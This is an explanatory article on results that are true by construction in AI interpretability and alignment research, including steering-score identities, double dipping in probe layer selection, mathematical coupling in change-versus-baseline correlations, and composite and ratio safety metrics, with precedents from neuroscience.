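# Results that are true by construction in alignment and interpretability research

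## What it means for a result to be true by construction

A result is true by construction when the definitions, labels, selection rule or fitting procedure behind it guarantee it, or nearly guarantee it, whatever the system under study is like. This is an old fault in statistics and brain imaging. It also affects AI alignment, which is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and interpretability, which is the study of how they work inside. Researchers in these fields often build the measuring instrument, write the labels and train the model themselves.

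A small case shows the essentials. While a language model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations. Suppose a researcher has a vector that she takes to stand for honesty. She adds it to the activations, measures how far they now point along that vector, and reports that the model has become more honest inside. Write the activations as h, the vector as w, with length 1, and the honesty score as the dot product w·h. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use a common form of this intervention, which replaces h with h + a‖h‖w, where ‖h‖ is the length of h and a is a strength that the experimenter picks. The new score is

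w·(h + a‖h‖w) = w·h + a‖h‖,

because w·w = 1. If h has length 50 and a is 0.2, the score goes up by 10. It does so in any model and on any text, and a vector from a random number generator would do as well as one that has something to do with honesty. The reported rise is arithmetic.

But the push may or may not change what the model does. Sadeghi and Becker judged their vectors by changes in behaviour, at a fixed level of disturbance to unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the vector that best detected the concept was not the one that best shifted behaviour in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept they tried. *Don't Ask* (2026) describes a similar check in which a second language model is given two answers in random order and picks the one closer to the intended trait. On pairs without any push, it should pick correctly half the time. Its accuracy rose with the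 strength of the push in 30 of 32 pairings of model and concept, whereas the score w·h would have risen in all 32 by construction.

### The basic terms

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. A language model computes one list of them, often several thousand numbers long, for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. A direction is a vector in the space of those lists that researchers take to stand for a concept. The simplest way to find one is to average the activations over texts that have the concept and subtract the average over texts that lack it.

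A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. A linear probe uses a direction w to give an activation vector h the score w·h, so the same direction can be used to detect a concept and to steer the model, which means pushing it towards that concept. Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

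Held-out data are data that nobody used to fit, tune or select anything in the analysis. A null model is a version of the system or the data that is known to lack the claimed property and goes through the same analysis for comparison. In the honesty case, using a random vector as a null model would have exposed the mistake.

### Two grades, and a test for both

Some results of this kind are exact identities, which no data could contradict. The rise of a‖h‖ is one. *False perfection in machine prediction* (Hagmann and Riezler, 2021) describes another in medicine. The current definition of sepsis requires a change of at least two points in an organ-failure score following an infection, and that score comes from thresholds on measurements such as creatinine and bilirubin. In an overview of 22 studies that used machine learning to predict sepsis, all but one took their labels from rules like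 these, and the standard datasets contain the measurements used in the rules. A flexible enough model can then reconstruct the definition and score almost perfectly. When Hagmann and Riezler examined the liver and kidney parts of the score, the contribution of every clinical variable other than the defining measurements fell to zero. This criticism is weaker for early warning, where the label depends on future measurements.

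Other results are nearly guaranteed. Data without the effect usually give the same result, though no mathematical identity forces it. Suppose the researcher in the honesty case adds her vector at one layer and reads the score a few layers later. In the usual kind of language model, each block adds its output to a running sum, so the added vector stays in the sum unless later blocks cancel it. They might cancel it, but a random vector tested the same way should also show a rise, so the rise is still poor evidence about honesty.

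Both grades can be checked by asking what the number would have been if the claim were false. If it would have been the same, or nearly the same, it does not support the claim. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo formalizes this idea in *Severe Testing* (2025). Under her severity requirement, data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test that probably would have exposed it if it were false.

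Many Bayesian statisticians disagree because they hold the likelihood principle, on which all the evidence in a result lies in the ratio of its probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the rival. The severity of the test adds nothing. Mayo objects that this ratio can look strong even when the analyst found the hypothesis by searching the data. Both camps see no evidence in an exact identity, since it has probability 1 under both hypotheses and the ratio is therefore 1. The dispute matters for results that selection makes nearly certain.

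Sometimes algebra can show whether a result is true by construction. Otherwise, somebody has to change the system and see whether the number changes. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) admits to spending four months mistaking properties of a measuring set-up for findings about language models. In this set-up, the model repeatedly replaces each token in a ring with a new guess based on its r nearest neighbours on either side. Two copies of the ring start with one token different and use the same random numbers, so every later difference between them stems from that token. The main measurement is how fast the difference grows.

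This growth rate depended on r in the same way in 19 models, and that dependence gives no information about any of them. The growth rate at a fixed r does carry information about training. In one model, it rose from −0.0185 at training step 256 to +0.0679 at step 512 with the same set-up.

Vera Zúñiga also retracts a sharp "phase transition", located to three decimal places, and attributes it to the probe. At low temperature, where sampling is least random, the newline token had taken over 81 of the 96 positions. The probe may not be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 medium did not collapse in this way under the same set-up. The effect seems to need a certain kind of model as well as a certain kind of ring, and real cases often have such mixed causes.

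### The precedent in neuroscience

Brain imaging researchers publicly confronted this problem in 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a signal related to blood flow in about 100,000 small cubes of tissue, called voxels. That is too many to discuss individually, so researchers select the interesting ones and analyse those further. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues used the term "double dipping" for using the same data in both the selection and the later test, which is also commonly called circular analysis.

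Their demonstration used data from a real experiment, in which people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The analysts kept every voxel in one region of the visual system whose response differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They split the data only after this selection, training a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with accuracies above 90%, where chance was 50%. When they put random numbers through the same steps, they got equivalent accuracies.

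The classifier was trained and tested on separate runs, but the voxels had been selected using all the runs. The selection favoured voxels that happened to behave alike in odd and even runs, and the classifier then picked up that likeness. When the analysts selected voxels from the training runs alone, accuracy fell to chance both on the random numbers and for the judgement task in the real data. Accuracy for the kind of object fell only to about 75% and remained significant. The finding about the judgement task had been an artefact and the finding about the kind of object had been true but inflated, a difference that could not be seen from the original accuracies.

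Double dipping can seriously bias a result without coming close to guaranteeing it. In a simulation by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, a brain region responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They selected voxels by the difference between A and D, then tested for a nonexistent difference between A and B. The test was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs, four times the expected rate, but the other 80 runs correctly showed no significant difference.

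Kriegeskorte and colleagues also surveyed the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. Of these, 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis of this kind, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on that analysis and the distortion may be small. They did note that researchers have an incentive to make the error, because it makes results look better and therefore easier to publish.

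Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) demonstrated a different problem, multiple comparisons, in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 showed a significant response at p < 0.001, but none did after correction for the number of tests. The salmon is a null model, since a dead brain cannot respond to the photographs. At that threshold, 8,064 tests should produce about eight false positives by chance, so a finding that some part of the brain responds is almost guaranteed. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues distinguish this problem from double dipping, which inflates the estimates for voxels after an analyst has chosen them. Correcting for the number of tests does not prevent double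 dipping, and the simulation with conditions A, B and D gave a wrong result even with a rigorous correction at the selection stage.

The neuroscientist Mikail Rubinov later extended the idea in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*. He calls an analysis circular if it tests a model in a way that almost invariably accepts the model. This definition is broader than double dipping and close to "true by construction". Rubinov distinguishes circular analysis of noise from circular analysis of knowledge. In circular analysis of noise, which includes double dipping, a chance pattern looks like an effect and the finding fails to replicate. In circular analysis of knowledge, the effect is real and replicates every time, but it restates something already known because the null model left that knowledge out.

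Rubinov illustrates this with a duck throwing back its head, which from some angles looks like a skvader, the winged hare of Swedish legend. Someone who forgets about ducks can show with sound statistics that a photograph of it fits a skvader. In his worked example, a toy brain network has a supposedly special feature, a "controllable core", and whether this is a discovery or redundant depends on what the null model includes. The network scores 3.02 on the feature. Random networks that share only its pattern of connections per node score about 2.72, a significant difference (p < 0.01). Random networks that also share its clusters, which neuroscientists already knew about, score about 3.00, and the difference is no longer significant (p = 0.36).

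By Rubinov's count, 56% of the network-neuroscience studies he evaluated had at least one analysis of this sort. He extrapolates to more than three thousand such studies over a decade, an estimate he calls rough, and he did not assess how much the fault harmed individual conclusions. Linda Douw, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam who welcomed the argument, told The Transmitter that restating old facts in new terms is not always a problem, but becomes one when researchers believe the new terms should replace what the field knew.

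Complaints of this kind appeared early in interpretability research. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) wrote that some popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an input had given researchers the results they hoped for, whether or not those results were true, and several later methods turned out to "explain" networks with random weights.

### Faults that resemble it

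Overfitting is the most closely related problem. A model with many adjustable parameters fits the accidents of its training data. In 100 dimensions, for example, a flat boundary can separate 100 points perfectly into any two groups, even when all the points come from the same distribution. Kriegeskorte and colleagues regard double dipping as another view of overfitting, and the mechanism is the same. But testing on held-out data exposes ordinary overfitting, whereas in double dipping the supposedly held-out data have already helped with the selection, so the result still looks good. When the result is an exact identity, even completely fresh data don't help, because w·h rises by a‖h‖ on every new text and the sepsis model scores well on every new patient whose chart includes the defining measurements. Fresh data don't expose circular analysis of knowledge either.

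Benchmark contamination means that a model's training data includes test questions. The score then overstates the model's ability because of how that particular model was trained. The benchmark's design does not force a high score, and a model that had never seen the questions could fail them. Hagmann and Riezler make a similar distinction for leaked clues. In one medical dataset, patient numbers revealed the diagnosis because patients with and without the disease came from different hospitals. That link was an accident of how the data were collected, whereas the link between creatinine and the organ-failure score is part of the score's definition.

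A poor proxy is a number that measures something real, but not what the claim is about. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this separately from errors of estimation. Its example is a probe that reads a concept well from a network's activations, which researchers then report as evidence that the network computes with the concept. If the probe's AUROC is 0.95 when it could have been 0.55, the researchers have learned something about the activations, but it doesn't follow that the network uses the concept. The boundary between poor proxies and results that are true by construction is not sharp, however. If probes on networks with random weights also reach an AUROC near 0.95, the number is both a poor proxy for use and nearly guaranteed.

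### When a guaranteed result is legitimate

Guaranteed results have honest uses, most obviously as theorems. Sadeghi and Becker prove that multiplying the ideal linear probe for two classes by the covariance matrix of the activations (the table of how they vary together) gives a vector that points exactly along the difference between the class means. No experiment could refute this, and they present it as algebra. The theorem helps explain why the best probe and the best steering vector can differ, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

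Researchers can also use an identity to check code. In many language models, the change in activations across a block must equal the sum of what its two parts contribute. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes tools that verify this sum on every run, with a typical error of about one part in ten million. Vera Zúñiga ran a similar check on a simple simulated system for which theory predicts every cell. The program matched the prediction exactly on a ring of 4,096 cells over 1,500 steps. A comparison outside the range of the theory, where some mismatches were expected, gave 16, which showed that the check could detect a failure.

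Other checks concern the intervention. Researchers change activations through hooks, pieces of code that step in partway through the computation. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) counts a run as valid only if hooks with a change of zero leave the model's outputs unchanged. A hook can also fail by silently doing nothing. An identity can guard against that too, because once a hook has removed a direction w from the activations, the score w·h at that point must be zero. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removed a small set of directions from a model's activations throughout its training on bad advice. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equally large random set of directions changed nothing. That is a finding about the model, whereas a score of zero along the removed directions would follow from the removal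 itself.

These uses pass the test because they support a different claim, that the code is correct. If the code were wrong, the sums would not match and the untouched outputs would drift. The honesty score can also be used this way. A rise of exactly a‖h‖ is good evidence that the program added w at the right layer and with the right strength, because a dead or misplaced hook would have left the score unchanged. The rise is still no evidence that w stands for honesty.

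## Scores that share terms with the thing they measure

The honesty score had to rise because the vector w appeared in both the intervention and the measurement. Shared terms are harder to spot in everyday statistics, where researchers compute two numbers from overlapping data and report how they are related.

### Change against baseline

Suppose a developer sends 100 dangerous requests to each of six language models, applies a safety intervention and sends 100 more. The intervention does nothing, and every model has the same 80% chance of refusing any request. Luck alone then typically moves a score by about 4 points. The developer might see these invented results:

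| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 81 | +7 |
| B | 77 | 74 | −3 |
| C | 79 | 83 | +4 |
| D | 81 | 86 | +5 |
| E | 83 | 77 | −6 |
| F | 86 | 79 | −7 |

The average score is 80 both times, but the three models that started lowest gained an average of 2.7 points, and the three that started highest lost an average of 2.7. The correlation between starting score and change is −0.71. The developer could truthfully write that the least safe models improved most.

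The algebra is short. Let X and Y be the scores before and after, with the same variance σ² and correlation r. The covariance of X with Y − X is rσ² − σ², and the variance of Y − X is 2(1 − r)σ², so

corr(X, Y − X) = −(1 − r)/√(2(1 − r)) = −√((1 − r)/2).

This is −0.71 when r = 0, −0.5 when r = 0.5 and −0.22 when r = 0.9, and it is never positive. The change subtracts X, so bad luck the first time both lowers a model's baseline and raises its measured improvement.

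Real models differ in safety, so r is usually well above zero. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (Fontanari and Santos, 2025) argues that the right comparison is a treatment that affects everyone equally. In that case, regressing change on baseline gives a slope of R − 1, where R is the repeatability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences. If true refusal rates have a standard deviation of 8 points and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 4, R is 64/(64 + 16) = 0.8 and the slope is −0.2. A model that scores 10 points below average should then gain 2 points on the retest even if the intervention does nothing.

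Karl Pearson described a related problem in 1897. Dividing two unrelated measurements by a third makes the two ratios correlate, at about 0.5 if all three measurements vary by the same small percentage. Medical researchers call the general problem mathematical coupling. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) describes how many trials of blood-pressure drugs found the largest falls in patients with the highest initial pressure, which led people to conclude that the drugs were more potent in those patients. The association disappeared under more suitable analyses.

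The best-known correction, Oldham's method, correlates the change with the average of the two scores instead of the first score. The covariance is then (var Y − var X)/2, which is zero when the scores are equally spread out before and after, as they are in the table. The method can mislead if the intervention affects some models more than others for reasons unrelated to their baseline, because this widens the spread and can hide a real negative relation. It can also mislead if the scale has a ceiling, which narrows the spread and can create a negative relation that isn't real.

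Blomqvist's method corrects the slope b to (b + k)/(1 − k), where k = 1 − R is the share of variance due to measurement error. With b = −0.2 and k = 0.2, the corrected slope is zero. In simulations of children's body mass index, Chiolero and colleagues found that this method gave the right answer on average if k was accurate. Fontanari and Santos find it too variable in small and moderate samples, and prefer to compare the uncorrected slope with R − 1. AI researchers have an advantage because they can estimate R by rerunning a benchmark. They can also take the baseline from one half of the questions and the change from the other half, so that the two don't share the same measurement error.

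When two scores share a term, zero is the wrong null value for their correlation, but the relation may still be real. Stroke researchers argued for years over the proportional recovery rule, which says that most patients regain about 70% of the movement they could regain. Critics attributed the evidence to the shared term, a problem called mathematical coupling. In *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) simulated patients whose final scores were uncorrelated with their first scores and had only 16% of their variance. The correlation between baseline and change is then about −0.93, but coupling doesn't explain why the final scores were so similar. Goldsmith and colleagues also found associations in several real datasets that coupling could not account for. They concede that a ceiling can also narrow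 the spread, so researchers who rule out coupling still have to compare other explanations. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* adds that the slope of recovery on initial impairment and the slope of final score on initial score always sum to 1, so the two regressions describe a single relation.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a correlation of this kind. Gringras ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model and organize its work. A map-reduce scaffold splits a question into sub-questions, has the model answer them separately and merges the answers. Across 23 combinations of model and benchmark, higher direct scores went with larger drops under map-reduce (rank correlation −0.41, p = 0.0495). Gringras points out that the direct score is also used to calculate the drop, and treats the association as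 descriptive. The p-value is for a test against zero, but unrelated direct and map-reduce scores with equal spread would produce a correlation of about −0.7.

In Gringras's scores for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the correlation between the direct score and the change is −0.89 across the five models tested. Oldham's method gives −0.70 (p ≈ 0.19 with so few models). Luck in the choice of questions can't explain much of this. With about 500 questions per model, the reliability R is close to 0.98, so luck should produce a slope near −0.02, and the actual slope is −0.80. But the pattern depends heavily on Llama 4, whose resistance to sycophancy rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Without Llama 4, the ordinary correlation is still −0.66, but Oldham's is only −0.09. The scores therefore support a large change in Llama 4 but not a general rule that weak models gain most.

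*GRADE* (2026), a study of how to predict when AI agents will fail at a task, tests whether a shared term could explain one of its own correlations. It first predicted failure from the size of each run, then added information about which steps relied on which earlier ones. Across six datasets, the extra information tended to help less where size alone already predicted well (r = −0.66). But the gain is the combined AUROC minus the size-only AUROC, so the size-only score is on both sides of the correlation. *GRADE* therefore held the size-only scores fixed and paired them with the combined scores in all 720 possible ways. The observed correlation was typical of these pairings (p = 0.56), and the paper concludes that arithmetic alone could have produced it. The test doesn't show whether the extra information helps in any particular dataset.

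*Fisher-Rao Distance Detects Shifts in Kinematic Profiles under Cognitive Load* (2026), a study of human movement, reports the average correlation under its null model as an "artifact floor". This shows readers how much of the observed correlation to expect from the null model alone.

### Composite scores and their parts

An average shares a term with each score that goes into it. Suppose a safety index is the mean of k independent benchmark scores with equal variance. Each benchmark supplies 1/k of the index's variance, so its correlation with the index is 1/√k. With four benchmarks the correlation is 0.5, which is statistically significant across 20 models (p ≈ 0.02). Suppose one of the four measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A developer who cites the 0.5 as evidence that the index tracks jailbreak resistance has only shown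 that the index includes the jailbreak score. Correlating the jailbreak score with the average of the other three removes the shared term, and in this example the result is zero.

If every pair of benchmarks has correlation ρ, the formula becomes √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k). The combined score can correlate positively with each benchmark even when the benchmarks correlate negatively with each other. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found a group of 188 models whose scores on a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark had a correlation of −0.64. An equal mix of the two has a correlation of √(0.36/2) = 0.42 with each, and Sha and Zhao prove that no other mix with positive weights correlates more strongly with both.

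Safety benchmarks conflict in this way too. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted statistical models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Two, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, reward refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Estimated ability on either of the first two correlated between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. An equal mix of two scores correlated at −0.7 would correlate 0.39 with each, so an index could appear to measure both skills even though models that are better at one are usually worse at the other.

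Rivera and colleagues therefore examined how the benchmarks relate to each other. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly, while three factors together explained 77%. Some factor will always explain the most variance, even in noise, so they compared their results with those from 1,000 random datasets. The third factor explained more variance than its random counterpart and the fourth did not, though another version of the test supported only two factors. Gringras reached a similar view of composite scores by estimating their reliability. The estimate for a single score across the four benchmarks was 0.251, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, which is too uncertain to support decisions about releasing a model.

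*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) correlates a capabilities score, built from 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, with benchmarks that people use to measure safety. The safety benchmarks are not part of the capabilities score, so any correlation between them is not the result of a shared term. MT-Bench, which rates conversation and is often used to measure alignment, correlated 0.79 with capabilities.

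Including MT-Bench in the capabilities score would have mattered little, because the capability benchmarks already correlated 0.675 with each other on average. With correlations that high, a benchmark included in a simple average of 12 benchmarks correlates about 0.84 with that average, and an equally related benchmark left out of it correlates about 0.81. If the benchmarks were independent, the figures would be 0.29 and 0. A shared term therefore inflates the correlation most when the parts have little in common, which is also when a composite score most needs to be justified.

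Shared terms can also enter when researchers fill in missing data. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), a test of how well models judge their own confidence, compared its results for eight models with five outside benchmarks. For four of the benchmarks, the researchers estimated some scores from a model's family and general capability. They recognized that this favoured agreement by construction and did not claim that outside benchmarks validated their composite score. The one benchmark with verified scores gave a correlation of 0.64, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.93.

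*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) grades benchmarks on three components and discloses that one of them correlates "by construction" with how widely developers report a benchmark. The other two correlate only weakly with how widely it is reported, and the total score correlates moderately. The same problem arises when one test produces several related scores. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks, several of which derive multiple headline numbers from the same runs. One of them, NESSiE, reports how often a model is safe, how often it is helpful and how often it is both. The joint rate can't exceed either of the others, so some agreement between them is guaranteed. Solanke still favours the joint rate, because a model can't score well on it by refusing everything.

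### Reading along an edited direction

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher steers a model by adding αv to its activations h, where v has length 1. She knows that the score v·h must rise, so she uses a second probe u, also of length 1 and trained separately for the same concept, as an independent check. But at the same point in the network, u·h changes by α(u·v), which she could have calculated before running the model. If α is 10 and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the second score rises by 6. The score along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically change by only about 0.16. The second probe's score changes more only because the two probes point in similar directions.

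Ablating a direction v replaces each activation h with h − (v·h)v. Every score along v is then zero, so the old probe's AUROC is 0.5 whatever information the activations still contain. Training a new probe may not reveal that information either. If v is the difference between the average activations of two classes, removing it makes the averages equal, and a logistic-regression probe fitted to the same data can do no better than guess from the class frequencies. A more flexible probe might still find the concept, for instance if one class clusters near the average while the other lies on both sides of it. Finding it would show that the information had survived, while failing to find it would be evidence of removal only against probes of that kind.

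Behaviour is a better test of steering. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) steered four language models towards chosen topics and checked whether the topic appeared in the generated text. They also measured the text's coherence and compared steering with asking for the topic in the prompt. Steering could have failed these tests, and it often made the text less coherent and did worse than prompting.

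Even a score based on the model's output can be partly guaranteed by arithmetic. One method Bhalla and colleagues tested, the logit lens, reads activations through the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for each possible next token. Using this matrix to push the final activations towards "Paris" therefore raises the score for "Paris" almost automatically. The guarantee is weaker at earlier layers. Bhalla and colleagues found that lens methods did best on simple, concrete topics. They attributed this to misleading correlations in the probes and to bad labels on the units of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Some of the advantage could also come from the overlap between the lens and the output. A harder test would exclude the word "Paris" and count references to the Seine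 or the Louvre.

### Attributions that must add up

Attribution methods divide a model's output among its input features. Some, including integrated gradients, satisfy a completeness axiom, which requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for a reference input, called the baseline. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and credits each feature with the change in output that its own movement causes. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, these credits sum to the total difference whether the network is trained or has random weights, so checking the sum tests the code.

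Suppose a filter scores the danger of a request as x₁x₂, where x₁ = 3 measures hostile intent and x₂ = 2 measures technical detail. The output is 6. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 3 to each input. From (3, 0), it assigns all 6 to technical detail, and from (0, 2), all 6 to hostile intent. The filter outputs 0 at all three baselines, so each set of attributions sums to 6, and the sum gives no reason to prefer one set over another. Setting either input to zero is more informative, because the score drops to 0, which shows that a nonzero score requires both.

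### Ratio scores and their reference points

Changing the baseline can also change a score, even when the system stays the same. Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by "loss recovered". Loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next token, and researchers measure how much it increases when they replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) divide that increase by the increase from replacing the activations with zeros, then subtract the result from 1 to get the share recovered.

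If a model's loss is 3.0 and rises to 3.4 with the reconstruction and to 11.0 with zeros, the share recovered is 1 − 0.4/8.0 = 95%. Replacing the activations with their average instead might raise the loss only to 5.0, and the same reconstruction would then recover 1 − 0.4/2.0 = 80%. With either reference point, the reconstruction lowers the probability that the model gives to the correct token by about a third on a typical token. Zeros are an easy reference point to beat because they can disrupt the computation completely. Explained variance, another common score for autoencoders, also depends on a reference point, usually the average activation.

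Loss recovered is a ratio, and it becomes meaningless when its denominator is close to zero. Heap and colleagues note that it makes sense only for trained models, because a randomized model predicts badly whether it gets its own activations, a reconstruction of them or zeros.

Gringras used a ratio of this form to study why map-reduce lowered safety scores. The scaffold had usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing on the parts, so Gringras restored them and measured how much of the loss this recovered. GPT-5.2 gave 176 safe answers out of 200 directly, 146 under map-reduce and 158 with the options restored, so restoring them recovered 12/30 = 40% of the loss. The map-reduce score appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Five fewer safe answers under map-reduce would have raised the recovery to 17/35 = 49%, and five more would have lowered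 it to 7/25 = 28%.

The ratio also changes the order of the models. Opus 4.6 recovered 91% of its loss and DeepSeek V3.2 only 66%, although DeepSeek, which had lost more, gained more safe answers (40 against 29). Performance gap recovered (PGR), a common score in alignment research, has the same structure. Gringras also reports the differences in percentage points, which don't depend on the size of the original loss. Restoring the options gained 14.5 points for Opus, 20 for DeepSeek, 11 for Mistral Large 2, 6 for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The claim that missing options caused part of the drop is well supported for the first three models, borderline for GPT-5.2, whose confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 11.5 points, and unsupported for Llama 4.

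## Probes and the labels they are trained on

A probe depends on more of the researcher's choices than a ratio score, for which she picks a reference point. With a probe, she decides which examples to score, which layer of the network to read and what the labels mean, and any one of these choices can determine the result in advance.

### How researchers build a probe

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) use a typical probing method in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They wanted to know whether language models represent the factors people weigh when assigning blame, such as whether someone acted on purpose or could have foreseen the harm. They labelled short stories yes or no on each factor, ran a model on every story, and recorded its activations h just before it gave its judgement. At each layer they fitted a logistic regression, which finds a direction w and an offset b that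 make σ(w·h + b) as close as possible to the labels. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

They then scored each probe on stories that had not been used to fit it. One part of their collection had eight types of scenario, and they trained on seven and tested on the eighth because stories of the same type share events and wording. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* similarly keeps the true and false versions of a sentence together in either the training set or the test set, because their shared topic could leak between the sets if they were split.

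### Scoring on the fitting data

An example with random numbers shows why these precautions matter. We draw n vectors for each of two classes in d dimensions, with every coordinate an independent normal number of mean 0 and variance 1. Both classes have the same distribution, so their sample means differ only by chance. Each coordinate of the difference has variance 1/n + 1/n = 2/n, so the squared length of the difference is about 2d/n. If we use this difference as the probe's direction, the average scores of the two classes are about √(2d/n) apart, while the scores within each class have a standard deviation of about 1.

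With 4,096 dimensions and 50 examples per class, the gap between the classes is √(8,192/50) = 12.8 standard deviations, so the AUROC on the fitting data is effectively 1. Fresh vectors are unrelated to the direction, so both classes have the same distribution of scores and the held-out AUROC is 0.5. More data shrinks the gap only slowly. With 8,192 examples per class, the gap on pure noise is still one standard deviation, and the AUROC on the fitting data is 0.76.

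Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which reduces the effect. The effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)²/Σλ², then replaces d in the formula, where the λ are the variances along the principal axes. Even with only 100 effective dimensions, 50 examples per class give a gap of 2 standard deviations and an AUROC of 0.92 on noise.

### Choosing the best layer on the test set

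Researchers usually fit a probe at every layer and report the best one. If they pick it by its test score, they are using the same data to choose the layer and to evaluate it. This is the same double dipping that the brain-imaging researchers did with voxels.

If a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, its AUROC on n₁ positive and n₂ negative cases has a standard deviation of √((n₁ + n₂ + 1)/(12n₁n₂)). With 50 cases per class, this is √(101/30,000) = 0.058. The largest of 32 independent normal draws is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. So if 32 layers each have such a probe and their scores are independent, the best AUROC should average 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.058 = 0.62. Each probe has a 5% chance of scoring above 0.595, which gives an 81% chance that at least one of the 32 does.

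Neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so searching 32 layers of a real network amounts to fewer than 32 independent tries. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* measured the effect of this search on 45 pairs of true and false sentences, in a model with 29 layers to choose from. It randomly swapped "true" and "false" within the pairs and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layer, 200 times. The best layer's score averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in 5% of the runs. With the real labels it was 0.938, so the choice of layer can't explain that result, though it could have explained a score of 0.65.

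The size of the bias varies a good deal between studies. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the best of 12 layers with a layer chosen on other data and found average differences in accuracy of only 0.001 to 0.019. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) studied networks trained on electrical recordings of the brain and found that choosing the layer on the test set added 0.034 to the score on average and 0.191 in the worst case. This difference can't be negative, because it is the highest score of any layer minus the score of one layer, so only its size is a finding.

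Choosing a layer by its test score biases comparisons between layers. Suppose a researcher reports that a middle layer holds more information than the output layer. If she chose the layer with the highest test score from a set that included the output layer, its score can't be lower than the output layer's. When Jeon and colleagues chose the layer on separate validation data, the difference changed sign in 9 of 36 comparisons.

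Choosing a probe's layer on the test set can also hide a weakness. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical statements in textbook language and tested them on other styles of writing. The gap in AUROC between styles averaged 0.095 with the best layer for each model and style, but 0.160 with a single layer per model, chosen on textbook language alone. Someone who deploys a probe may not be able to change layers to suit each writer, so the larger gap is closer to what they would get.

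The same problem arises when researchers choose among whole probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained many deception probes, each on data created with different instructions, and tested them on ten datasets. Their standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689. The single probe that did best on separate validation examples averaged 0.721. When they picked the best probe for each dataset by its score on that same dataset, the average rose to 0.797.

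Part of the extra gain may be real, since ten probes can fit ten kinds of deception better than one can. Natarajan and colleagues tested this by choosing the best probe on half of a dataset and ranking all the candidates on the other half. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. The choice is therefore not just luck, but the ranking doesn't measure how much of the gain would remain on new data.

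One standard remedy is to choose the layer without the test data, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does by cross-validation within the training set. In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) went further and fitted truth directions on simple arithmetic statements, then applied them to logic puzzles in which statements refer to each other. Bae used only layers that had passed a validation check, and fixed the analysis plan before reading any activations from the main study. The directions recovered the answer when truth values could be worked out step by step (AUROC 0.69 to 0.85), but not when the references were circular (0.44 to 0.51).

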